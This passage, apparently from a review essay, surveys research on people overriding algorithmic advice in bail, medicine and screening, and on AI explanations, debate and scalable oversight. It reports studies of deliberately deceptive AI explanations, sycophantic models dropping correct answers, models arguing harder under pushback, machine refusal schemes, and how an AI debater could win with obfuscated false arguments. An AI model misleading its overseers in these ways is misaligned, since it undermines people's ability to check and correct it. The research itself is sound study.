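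The result would be misleading if the judges were pursuing some other goal, such as preventing violence even if that meant more missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues checked several possibilities. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. A more sophisticated algorithm outperformed 95% of them.

### What the better judges did

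The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify these judges reliably, so Angelova and colleagues compared a group likely to be better with a group likely to be worse. The difference doesn't seem to be luck, since a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half fairly well.

The better judges did not override less often. They overrode at similar risk scores and treated the algorithm's own inputs, such as earlier arrests, in much the same way as the worse judges did. The difference seems to lie in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have:

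- The worse judges were less likely to release people with no phone number or with an out-of-state address, neither of which is a particularly good predictor of misconduct.
- They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or about whom the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor. Both of these do predict misconduct.
- They jailed more low-risk defendants just after hearing a case in which *somebody else* had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.
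- They set money bail about 10 percentage points more often at the same risk score. The better judges were more likely to require supervision, or drug and alcohol treatment.

In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. Years of experience, political affiliation and having a law degree didn't predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

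Requiring these judges to explain their overrides would have exposed few of their mistakes. "Lives out of state" is a respectable reason and takes a few seconds to type. A supervisor would probably accept it, and the judge would have no cause to doubt herself. The effort of giving reasons might prevent some overrides, and most of the overrides in this city were worth discouraging, but it would also discourage the half-dozen or so judges who were improving on the algorithm. The reasons would be more useful as data. A court that recorded them for a few years could find out that an out-of-state address is a poor reason to jail someone, and tell its judges.

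### Differences between judges and by race

Judges vary widely in how often they follow the same tool. In a trial described in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, judges who saw an algorithm's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. An average like this can hide large differences between judges. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, area and earlier occupation helped predict how often they followed the recommendations, but half of the variation remained unexplained.

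Judges who followed the recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them at a low rate. Recidivism did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups, and racial disparities in detention were smaller among the judges who followed the recommendations more. Many refusals to release defendants therefore seem to have prevented no reoffending, which is consistent with the results of Angelova and colleagues.

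New York City's tool predicts only whether people will return to court. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 decisions from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended unconditional release for 88% of defendants, with very similar rates for Black, Hispanic and white people. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and only 30% of violent felony cases. The last group shows the clearest racial differences:

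| Violent felony cases in which the tool recommended unconditional release | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge released the defendant unconditionally | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge set bail | 44% | 39% | 29% |

Outcomes also varied by borough. People charged with a nonviolent felony and recommended for unconditional release got it 72% of the time in the Bronx, compared with 39–43% of the time in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

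The gap in release between Black and white defendants shrank from 17 points to 9 after accounting for other differences between the cases. Goh and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to the weight that judges gave to criminal history and unstable housing. The tool already includes both, so a judge who reads its recommendation and then holds an old conviction against the defendant is counting the conviction twice. A judge asked only "Why are you departing from the recommendation?" would answer "prior conviction", which would not reveal the double counting. It would be better to ask what the judge knows that the score leaves out.

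These judges may not have been overriding the tool, however. Goh and colleagues can't tell whether the judges considered it. If they ignored it, their decisions would sometimes match its recommendations by coincidence. New York's statute also requires judges to consider factors that the tool omits, such as whether the alleged crime involved serious harm, so some departures from the tool's recommendations may simply reflect the statute.

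### What counts as a departure

A legal duty to explain departures from a recommendation may rarely apply if the law defines "departure" narrowly. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating decisions to AI, describes an example from Virginia. When judges sentenced nonviolent offenders, a ticked box on the cover sheet meant that the risk tool recommended an alternative to prison. Judges had to give written reasons for any sentence outside the state's guideline range. But the state had widened that range to include both prison and the recommended alternative, so judges could ignore the recommendation without explaining why. Among offenders with the same risk score, Black defendants received 12–24% longer sentences. The figures can't show whether a duty to explain would have narrowed that gap.

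New Jersey's bail law, in force since January 2017, requires judges to explain in writing why they depart from a recommendation by the state's pretrial service. *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017), a decision of the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court, concerned a 20-year-old man charged with attempting to sexually assault an 11-year-old girl who lived nearby. The risk assessment tool scored him, on scales from one to six, at one for the risk of missing court and two for the risk of new crime. It didn't count juvenile offences, and he had a serious juvenile record for similar conduct. The pretrial service nevertheless recommended against release, and its report didn't explain why. The defence argued that a charge like his automatically led to that recommendation, and neither of the state's lawyers at the hearing knew whether this was true.

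The trial judge released the defendant on conditions, without giving written reasons for rejecting the recommendation to detain him. The Appellate Division held that the judge had to explain the decision, even if a computer had generated the recommendation. It also held that a recommendation to detain creates no presumption against release. A judge may treat the recommendation as initial evidence for detention but doesn't have to, and in most cases the prosecution must still prove by clear and convincing evidence that detention is necessary. The judge must therefore justify rejecting the recommendation, but release usually remains the default, so a weak reason is not enough to jail the defendant.

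The judge had to explain disagreeing with a recommendation that was itself unexplained. If the report had listed the charge as the trigger for the recommendation, the judge could have responded to that, and might also have noticed that the low scores left out the juvenile record.

In *State v. Baker* (2017), a trial court had again departed from a recommendation to detain without explaining why in writing. The Supreme Court of New Jersey sent the case back for written reasons and did not order the defendant's detention. This remedy respects the default, but it probably does little to improve the decision. A judge who writes reasons weeks after a ruling, because a higher court demanded them, already knows which conclusion the reasons must support. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* warns that people can easily use such reasons to rationalise a decision. The experiments on accountability suggest the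 same, since accountability seems to work best when people learn about it before they decide.

### Reasons for every restriction

In *Requiring Written Bail Determinations*, Smith (2026) proposes requiring courts to give written reasons whenever they do anything other than release a defendant on his own recognizance, that is, on his promise to return. This duty would not depend on any algorithm. The reasons would have to address the facts of the case and the factors listed in the state's law.

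Smith's main example is Harris County, Texas, where hearing officers dealt with up to 45 people in a row by video, spending one or two minutes on each. They mostly followed a schedule that set bail according to the offence. Judges reviewed the amounts a business day later and changed fewer than 1% of them in misdemeanour cases. The law required the officers to consider each defendant's circumstances, including his ability to pay, and Smith thinks having to write would make them do so.

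Under this rule, judges must justify restricting a person's freedom whatever the algorithm recommends, so a judge who follows a recommendation to detain has to write as much as one who detains someone against a recommendation. The rule fits the principle that Aijaz and colleagues defend if jailing someone needlessly is worse than releasing someone who then misses a court date. It fits less well if the concern is violent crime, because a judge who releases a dangerous person unconditionally, against the algorithm's advice, does not have to explain the decision.

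An obvious objection to Smith's rule is that it would require too much writing. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, only about 9% of defendants were released without conditions. The rule would have required roughly 34,000 written explanations there in about three and a half years, compared with about 6,800 if judges had needed to explain only their overrides. One federal appeals court rejected a requirement for written reasons in Harris County in 2018, partly because of the number of opinions involved, and another rejected a requirement for even spoken reasons in an Alabama case in 2022. Smith replies that if courts lack the resources to explain why they are jailing people, the fault lies with a system that prosecutes too many people.

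That may be right as a criticism of the system, but it doesn't improve the explanations. Smith accepts that courts might respond with delays and boilerplate, and suggests deadlines, case-specific facts and prompt review. In hospital override logs, people under time pressure quickly settle on a stock phrase. Reviewing the explanations would therefore matter more than writing them, and someone would have to pay for the review.

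### The right to override and the right to an explanation

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act gives the people overseeing a high-risk system the power to override it, and the Act does not require them to explain how they use that power. Article 14 also requires that they be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much.

Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the role a high-risk system played and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the organisation based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the uses in a list attached to the Act, including hiring, credit scoring and some uses in courts. It doesn't cover most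 diagnostic software, which counts as high-risk because it is a medical device and not because it is on the list.

The right in Article 86 applies most clearly when the human follows the AI. If a bank employee refuses a loan that the system recommended granting, the applicant may struggle to argue that the bank based its decision on the system's output. Article 86 could therefore protect people more against overreliance than against a bad override, the opposite of the American rules on departures.

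The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date both articles would start to apply to uses on the list. An amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025 delays Article 14 for these uses until as late as 2 December 2027, but doesn't delay Article 86 itself.

The table compares the duties:

| Rule | What triggers the duty to give reasons | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2011 | Setting money bail for a low- or moderate-risk defendant | A few spoken words |
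| Virginia sentencing | A sentence outside the widened range | Writing |
| New Jersey, 2017 | Departing from the pretrial service's recommendation | Writing |
| Smith's proposal | Any ruling except release on recognizance | Writing that addresses the facts and the law |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A request from the affected person | A clear explanation of the AI's role and the decision |

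None of these rules came with an experiment, so there is no good evidence on which of them leads to better decisions.

### A burden that no rule imposes

A physician who rejects an AI's advice may have to justify her decision to a jury if the patient is harmed and sues, even when her hospital never asks for a reason.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how jurors might react. In their study, 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories in which an AI system advised a physician on treatment. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly if she had accepted the advice. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting it to give standard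 care did not protect her in the same way.

The comparison suggests that jurors count agreement with the AI in a physician's favor, as well as adherence to ordinary practice. A physician who rejects advice to give standard care departs from both, so her harsher treatment might have nothing to do with the AI. But giving standard care against the AI's advice did not protect her, as it should have if jurors cared only about ordinary practice.

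*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) tested a case closer to breast screening. Participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it, although the radiologist's mistake was the same. Telling participants the AI's error rates tended to help the radiologist.

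Jurors need that information because the cases they see are not representative. Suppose that 19 out of 20 of an AI's flags are false alarms, and that a radiologist dismisses 20 flags. She is right 19 times, and those patients have nothing to sue about. The jury hears only about the twentieth, in which the AI was right, so ignoring the AI looks reckless. As with bail, one kind of mistake is much easier to see than the other. A physician who understands this has a reason to order more tests even when she is confident that the flag is false.

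This pressure may be weaker outside the United States. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in some legal systems court-appointed experts, not lay jurors, determine liability. An expert may be more likely than a juror to ask how often the AI raises false alarms, though hindsight can bias experts too.

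Physicians may also worry less once they have used a system for a while. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* describes interviews at a British hospital service that introduced AI to prioritise chest X-rays. Some radiologists were slightly wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. They pointed out that the software analysed only the current X-ray, while they could also see the patient's history and earlier images.

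A radiologist could record reasons like these when she dismisses a flag, and a lawyer might well advise her to. A note such as "unchanged since 2021" shows that she looked at the flag and had grounds for dismissing it. But a careless note could hurt her by showing that she saw the warning and gave it little thought. Neither Tobia and colleagues nor Bernstein and colleagues varied whether the physician had written down a reason. Adding a good note to some versions of the story and a poor one to others would show whether a written reason protects physicians, and how good it has to be.

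## Experiments in which the AI explains itself

A radiologist needs time to explain why she dismissed an AI's flag, and a lawyer may later use her explanation against her, whereas a language model can explain the flag in seconds. This is an argument for requiring the AI to justify a disagreement and letting physicians ignore any dissent that comes without reasons. The INSPIRE prompts did something like this by showing a risk estimate for the individual patient, but hospitals combined them with training and feedback, which makes the effect of the reasons hard to isolate. Laboratory experiments can isolate it by showing some people only the AI's answer and others the same answer with an explanation.

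An explanation helps when it exposes an error. If the system flags a lung scan and marks a bright spot as the reason, a physician who knows that the spot is a surgical clip can confidently dismiss the flag. But an explanation can also do harm, because a fluent paragraph about irregular edges makes a flag sound well founded whether or not there is a tumour. Which effect is larger seems to depend mostly on how easily the physician can check the explanation.

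In many of these experiments, people see the AI's answer before they have decided anything. These experiments test how people take advice, which may differ from how they respond when an AI contradicts them.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

The clearest evidence that explanations can help comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), which reports five studies with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

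In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Written directions ("left, left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version. Overreliance also fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

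Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by costs and benefits, and a simple model reproduces most of it. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $L$ the loss from a wrong answer, $w$ the work of solving the problem unaided and $v$ the work of checking the explanation. Suppose that checking always reveals an error and that solving always gives the right answer. The person then has three options:

| Strategy | Expected cost |
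|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | $(1-a)L$ |
| Ignore the AI and solve the problem | $w$ |
| Check the explanation, and solve the problem only if the AI is wrong | $v + (1-a)w$ |

Checking is the cheapest option when

$$v < aw \quad \text{and} \quad v < (1-a)(L-w)$$

With $a = 0.8$, accepting the AI's answer has an expected loss of $0.2L$. In an easy maze with $w = 0.1L$, people do better to solve it themselves, so they catch the AI's errors with or without an explanation. In a hard maze with $w = 0.3L$, they accept the AI's answer unless they get an explanation that is easy to check. A highlighted route with $v = 0.05L$ lowers the expected loss from checking to $0.11L$, so they check. Written directions with $v = 0.25L$ would lower it only to $0.31L$, so they would still accept the AI's answer.

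The second condition gets much harder to meet as the AI improves. For the hard maze, an explanation is worth checking if $v$ is below $0.14L$ when the AI is 80% accurate, but only if $v$ is below $0.014L$ when it is 98% accurate. People may therefore stop reading explanations they used to check carefully once the AI is good. This would be a sensible response to the AI's record, but they would miss more of the rare cases in which it is wrong.

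Mazes are a favourable test because people can fully verify the highlighted route by checking that it doesn't cross a wall. But a physician can look at the region a system has marked on a mammogram and still not know whether it is cancer. The AI also didn't contradict anyone in these studies, since its suggestion appeared along with the maze.

### Reasons that change which advice people reject

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) used a task where the explanation couldn't prove whether the AI's recommendation was right. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. The AI's recommendation appeared with each biography, so here too participants saw the advice before they answered.

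The experiment used two AI models. One relied on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other relied on words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies on which the models agreed, so every participant saw the same 14 recommendations. Only the highlighting differed: one group saw the first model's words highlighted, another saw the second model's, and a third saw no highlighting. Six of the recommendations were wrong, all in line with gender stereotypes. The models labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

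Neither kind of highlighting improved accuracy. People got 59.5% right with no highlighting, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have got 57.1% right.

The explanations did change *which* recommendations people rejected. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people who saw gendered words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words. They mostly overrode recommendations that fitted a stereotype, while those who saw job-related words tended to leave such recommendations alone, and both groups did so whether the recommendations were right or wrong. As a result, the gap between men's and women's error rates shrank in one group and grew in the other, though neither group became better at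 spotting mistakes.

These explanations were accurate. The gendered model did use the highlighted words, and people had good grounds to distrust its method. But both bad and respectable methods can reach right or wrong answers. Participants could learn something about the system from the highlighted words, but very little about the person in the biography. The words would have been more useful to an employer deciding whether to buy the system.

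People may also prefer not to see an AI's reasons, so requiring the AI to give them doesn't ensure that anyone reads them. *Preference for Explainable AI* reports an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override the most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

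### Written rationales for judgement calls

Language models can give much fuller reasons than highlighted words. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested such reasons in a competition for health projects run by MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, passed or failed 48 proposals using a list of criteria. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation, and some saw its recommendation with a written rationale. Those who received a recommendation saw it while judging the proposal, so GPT-4 was advising them, not contradicting a decision they had already made.

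Screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on an objective criterion, adding a rationale made no significant difference to whether screeners followed the recommendation. On subjective criteria, they followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale, and experts were no more resistant than non-experts.

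This fits the results from the mazes. A screener can check an objective claim against the application, but if GPT-4 writes that an idea lacks originality, she can only decide whether she finds that convincing. The result doesn't prove overreliance, because there was no right answer to compare with, and some of the rationales may have been convincing because they were good. More worryingly, a later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that rationales increased compliance without producing better decisions than bare recommendations, and that they may have led screeners to reject unconventional proposals with high potential. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that rationales can suppress what the researchers call "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects flawed advice.

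In the mouse-tracking data, screeners who clicked more on the AI's material when it recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds were also more likely to override it, especially if it gave a rationale. Lane and colleagues take this as a sign of closer scrutiny, but screeners who already disagreed with the AI may have been looking for support for their view.

### When the person has already answered

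In three other experiments, the AI actually contradicted people. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half of them also saw which features of the car had raised or lowered the AI's estimate. The researchers had tampered with the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

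On average, a participant switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations had opposing effects on the harmful switches:

| Path from finding the AI's reasoning clear to harmful switches | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.26 |
| Through more trust in the AI's competence | +0.21 |
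| Through holding the AI more responsible for the outcome | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.17 |

Other things being equal, people who found the reasoning clear were better at resisting wrong advice. But they also trusted the AI more and felt that the decision was partly the AI's, and those effects were larger. This is plausible, since people in the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues also felt less responsible when the AI left them a single option.

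The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the experimenters assigned only the explanations at random. The rest comes from a questionnaire participants filled in afterwards, and someone who has just switched to the AI's answer five times may well report that she trusts it. The explanations correlated only weakly with harmful switches (0.105), trust (0.097) and responsibility (0.100). In a sample of 200, each of these correlations could be due to chance.

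Matschak and colleagues recommend several safeguards. One is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's explanation, but their participants had already done that, so it evidently isn't enough by itself. Another is to make people justify *accepting* the AI's explanation, which would shift some of the burden of justification back to people who defer to the AI.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested deliberately misleading explanations. Their 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, which the researchers prompted to complete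 sentences such as "This is FALSE because...".

| | Effect of a wrong verdict alone | Further effect of a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| Belief in true headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

Adding reasons made wrong verdicts over 40% more persuasive. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking weren't significantly better protected, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation. But deceptive explanations for false headlines had less influence when the verdict didn't follow from the facts cited.

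The finding in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones, is less secure. Danry and colleagues measured how far people's ratings moved. An honest explanation will often agree with what someone already thinks and leave her rating little room to move, while a deceptive one will often contradict her. Deceptive explanations might therefore move ratings further even if they were no better as arguments. One of the paper's examples also shows how hard it is to label explanations correctly. It classes the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true, and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are in fact orange. (This was a trivia item, so it doesn't affect the results for headlines.)

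The timing of an AI's advice seems to matter. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, some advice appeared with the photographs, and some appeared only after a participant had made a decision that the AI contradicted. Participants followed the later advice less. They rejected wrong advice more confidently, but they also rejected more of the right advice, and their overall performance didn't change significantly.

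Experiments that show advice first may therefore exaggerate how readily a physician would give in to an AI that disputes her diagnosis. They may also underestimate how much she needs good reasons from it, since she would be more inclined to reject its advice when it's right.

### Arguing harder and giving way

None of these systems could answer an objection. A language model can, but it can replace a colleague only if it changes its answer in response to good objections and not bad ones. Current evidence suggests that models can both reject good objections and accept bad ones.

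Randazzo and colleagues, in *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025), studied management consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem and tried to check its work. When consultants questioned a fact, pointed out an inconsistency or pushed back, the model often responded with a fuller and more persuasive case for its original conclusion. In this study, the AI answered first and the person then disagreed. The danger is that consultants who check the model's work properly face more persuasion than those who don't check it.

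In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues found the opposite fault. They asked three leading models mathematical and medical questions and then disputed every answer. The models gave way in 58.2% of cases, moving to the right answer in 43.5% of all cases and abandoning a right answer for a wrong one in 14.7%. Objections that cited sources were the most likely to make a model abandon a right answer, even though the sources supported a false claim.

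On balance, the models improved by giving way when challenged, but only because the researchers knew the answers and pushed for the correct one whenever a model was wrong. A physician who pushes back doesn't know who is right. If she is wrong and insists, a model that gives way withdraws an objection that might have saved the patient.

The same model can be too reluctant to change its own answer and too easily swayed by criticism. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), Kumaran and colleagues had models answer a question and then receive advice from another model. The models were more reluctant to change an answer when they could see that they had given it, but they also gave too much weight to opposing advice compared with supporting advice. Because the advice came from a model, this isn't direct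 evidence about arguments with people. Newer models may also handle objections better than the ones in these studies.

Either fault makes it hard to learn anything from the fact that a model defends its answer. Let $r$ be the probability that the AI is right, given that it disagrees with the physician. Suppose she objects, and the AI stands firm with probability $h$ if it is right and $g$ if it is wrong. If it stands firm, the probability that it is right becomes

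$$\frac{rh}{rh + (1-r)g}$$

Only the ratio of $h$ to $g$ matters. For an AI that is right in 60% of disagreements, as in the retina example, the results would be:

| | Stands firm when right | Stands firm when wrong | Chance it is right if it stands firm | Chance it is right if it gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always argues back | 95% | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| Nearly always gives way | 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
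| Barely discriminates | 80% | 70% | 63% | 50% |
| Discriminates well | 90% | 30% | 82% | 18% |

In the first two rows, the physician learns nothing from the exchange, however long and well written it is. Seeing whether the AI maintains its position helps the physician substantially only in the last row.

A developer could measure $h$ and $g$ by disputing a sample of answers whose correctness is known, using both good and bad objections. Physicians could then know how much weight to give an answer that the model keeps after an objection. Until someone has done this for the system a physician uses, she should probably ignore how firmly it keeps to its answer and look for something in its explanation that she can check, such as an earlier scan she had forgotten about.

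### Asking less of the AI

If an AI's defence of its verdict is so hard to interpret, it may be better to ask for something simpler, such as evidence without a verdict. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina had people make decisions about nutrition with a simulated AI. When people saw a recommendation and an explanation, they decided better than without help but learned nothing about nutrition. When they saw only the explanation, they had to reach their own conclusion, and there was no AI verdict to contradict it. They again decided better, and they also learned about nutrition.

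This is attractive for training junior staff but less suitable as a safety net. A physician who has already called a scan normal might look at a marked region, see nothing alarming and never learn that the system rated cancer as very likely.

Another option is to show the best case for each side. Si and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), in which people judged factual claims with the help of a language model's explanations. People relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false reduced this overreliance, but people still did no better than those using a search engine. They saw the explanations before judging the claim, so again there was no human decision for the AI to contradict.

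A single model wrote both explanations in that study. A hospital could have a second model write the opposing one, which might help if the two models make different mistakes. Researchers working on AI oversight have developed this idea into debate between AIs. A reader who always sees two arguments can't treat the existence of an argument as a reason to believe its conclusion. But she will also see an argument against every correct answer, and a skilful writer can make that argument sound convincing.

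The least demanding option is for the AI to stay silent when it has little to offer. The decision model suggests that withholding weak disagreements could make people more receptive to good ones. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. In their experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants chose first, then saw the AI's response and could change their choice.

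Half of the participants, roughly, learned that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial. On two of the early decisions, they saw the message "No advice available." The others got advice every time, and on two early decisions it pointed them to a good option whatever they had chosen. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that differed from each participant's own choice, so it contradicted everyone. The table shows how often people accepted that recommendation:

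| | AI always advises | AI sometimes abstains |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly (top 30% or so) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Acceptance rose among self-rated experts when the AI sometimes abstained. It fell among everyone else, but by too little to rule out chance. If both conditions had the same mix of people, the two changes almost exactly cancel, and average acceptance was about 64% in each. A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that abstention has no effect.

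Abstention seems to have stopped the experts from losing patience. On decisions they had initially got wrong, experts in both conditions accepted advice at similar rates at first (57% and 61%). Acceptance later fell to 41% among those who got advice every time, but was 67% among those who had seen the AI abstain. The experts' final answers also seem to have become more accurate, though this result was exploratory.

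Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase in acceptance to reduced mental effort, since experts reported about 20% less effort when the AI sometimes abstained. But by their own estimate, reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 of the 15.1 percentage points. Perhaps the experts also respected the AI more for abstaining, though their confidence in its recommendations didn't rise significantly.

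Because the AI abstained at random and never gave bad advice, this experiment shows how people respond to abstention but not whether a real system would abstain at the right moments. A system that abstained when its advice would have been wrong would do more good than this one did, but one that abstained because it expected the physician to be annoyed would do harm, and she would have no way of knowing.

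### When a machine declines an instruction

A machine that refuses an instruction goes further than an advisor that dissents, because its refusal changes the default, as a hard stop does. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, a position paper with no experiment, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine should be able to refuse only if it can give reasons, and that the user should be able to contest many of those reasons. Their examples include a robot guide dog that won't cross the road because a driver is running a red light, and a robot taxi that won't make an illegal U-turn on the way to a hospital.

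The machine's reasons have to show why it refused and why it had no acceptable alternative. A refusal on grounds of safety needs a safety analysis, for instance, and a refusal on ethical grounds needs to name the norm and explain why that norm exists. The user then has to show that she has the authority to override the machine and agree to take on the liability. If the dispute is about ethics or law, the two sides must also go through a structured dialogue. Whether she can override at all depends on the kind of reason:

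| Why the machine refuses | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| It is unable to do the task | No |
| The task would endanger the user | Yes |
| The task would endanger other people or the surroundings | No |
| The task would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The task would be inefficient | In an emergency |

This divides the burden sensibly in many cases. A surgeon can insist if she accepts a risk to herself, but she can't accept a risk on behalf of a bystander. The hard part is classifying the refusals. According to the paper, a guide dog's owner should not be able to overrule it, but the table would let her, because she is the one in danger. Or suppose an assistant refuses to send phishing emails because that would be wrong. If that counts as an ethical refusal, a fraudster could override it by accepting a liability he doesn't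 intend to honour. It would be safer to treat it as a danger to other people, but then many other ethical refusals would become final too.

The scheme also assumes that the machine can respond well to objections. Slavkovik and colleagues recognise that a dialogue about ethics or law needs rules for when it ends. If the machine gives way to persistence, users can get their way just by continuing to object. If it always produces another argument, the debate over the U-turn may delay the taxi passenger's arrival at the hospital, so someone has to decide in advance what the taxi does when time runs out.

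## Debate, critique and assisted rating in AI oversight

In scalable oversight, a person may have to judge a proof she couldn't have written or a program too long for her to read, whereas the passenger in a robot taxi at least knows where he wants to go. Developers use such judgements to train AI systems, so if she regularly approves a certain kind of mistake, training can make that mistake more common.

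Researchers have proposed several protocols to help a human judge. In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a deployed model's answer is often already in the judge's position. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AIs take turns making short statements and a human decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. In critique, one AI looks for flaws in another's work and the human decides whether the flaws are real. In assisted rating, a person rates an AI's output with help from an AI, which she may ignore.

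| Protocol | Who must give reasons | What stands if the reasons are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | The one AI | The judge's own view, if she has one |
| Debate | Each AI, in answer to the other | Nothing in particular, since she must still pick a side |
| Critique | The critic, who must point to a flaw | The original answer |
| Assisted rating | The assistant, if its designers want it to | The rater's own rating |

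None of these protocols requires the human to give reasons, although experimenters often ask for them.

Debate could save the judge a lot of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. A second AI claims one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it, the second disputes a single step that relies on a software library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use. The judge can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the program.

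### An error that neither side can find

Debate works only if one of the AIs can find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the case where neither can find it as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Suppose an AI called Alice argues that a chemical plant is safe. Her argument consists of 200 calculations, all of which must be right, and one of them is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, has good reason to think the plant is unsafe, but neither he nor Alice can tell which calculation is wrong. There is only time to examine one calculation in full. If Bob has to name the faulty one, he can only guess, so Alice will win an average of 199 out of 200 such debates with a false conclusion.

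The judge can't solve this by taking Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because Bob could say the same about 200 correct calculations, and long arguments would then lose even when they are true. But if the critic has to find the error, a false argument wins whenever it is long enough.

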